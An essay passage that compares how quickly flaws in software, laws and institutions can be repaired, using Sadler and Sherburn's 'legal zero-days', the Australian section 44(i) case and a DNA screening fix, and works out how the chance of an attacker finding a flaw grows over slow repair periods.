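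People can sometimes stop an attack that nobody foresaw. A receptionist may become suspicious at the third call from the same voice, whereas a web form with a missing check will accept 10,000 changes of address in a night. A tax authority can challenge a scheme that follows the wording of a law but defeats its purpose. This kind of judgement doesn't help against legal zero-days, because Sadler and Sherburn's definition excludes flaws that officials could easily correct.

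### Whether repair needs agreement

Equal access to search may help defenders least with institutions, because a defender who finds a flaw often can't repair it without other people's consent. Sadler and Sherburn note that developers can patch software rapidly, while legal repairs often require a lengthy legislative process. In the Australian case, changing section 44(i) would have taken a national referendum. Their comparison of software and law is partly circular, because they only call a flaw a legal zero-day if it is slow to correct. It also overstates how quickly software gets fixed, since thousands of flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in November.

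The DNA case is the best evidence against the general claim, since competing companies agreed on a repair and distributed it within ten months. This was easier because the rule was already a program and could be changed by updating the software. Also, only a few firms made the screening tools, and nobody in the industry profited from the flaw. The same industry lacked these advantages when the problem was checking who its customers were, and in that case its consortium didn't accept that the system had failed.

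How hard a flaw is to fix seems to depend more on how many people have to agree, and whether any of them benefit from the flaw, than on whether the target is an institution. A bank can change its help-desk procedure without asking anyone's permission. A tax loophole is much harder to close once people have arranged their affairs around it, because they then have a reason to lobby against the change. The same loophole in a draft bill might take an afternoon to fix. The most promising time for defenders to search a law is therefore before it passes, although anyone else can search the bill too once it is public.

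Slow repair also gives attackers longer to find the flaw themselves. If an attacker has a 3% chance of finding it each month, the total chance is about 9% during a three-month software repair, 26% during a ten-month repair like the one for DNA screening, and 42% over 18 months. These figures understate the risk for a law, because an attacker can learn of the flaw by reading the amendment when a legislator introduces it. Some legislatures deal with this in tax law by making a change apply from the day they announce it, so anyone who learns of the flaw from the amendment is too late to exploit it.
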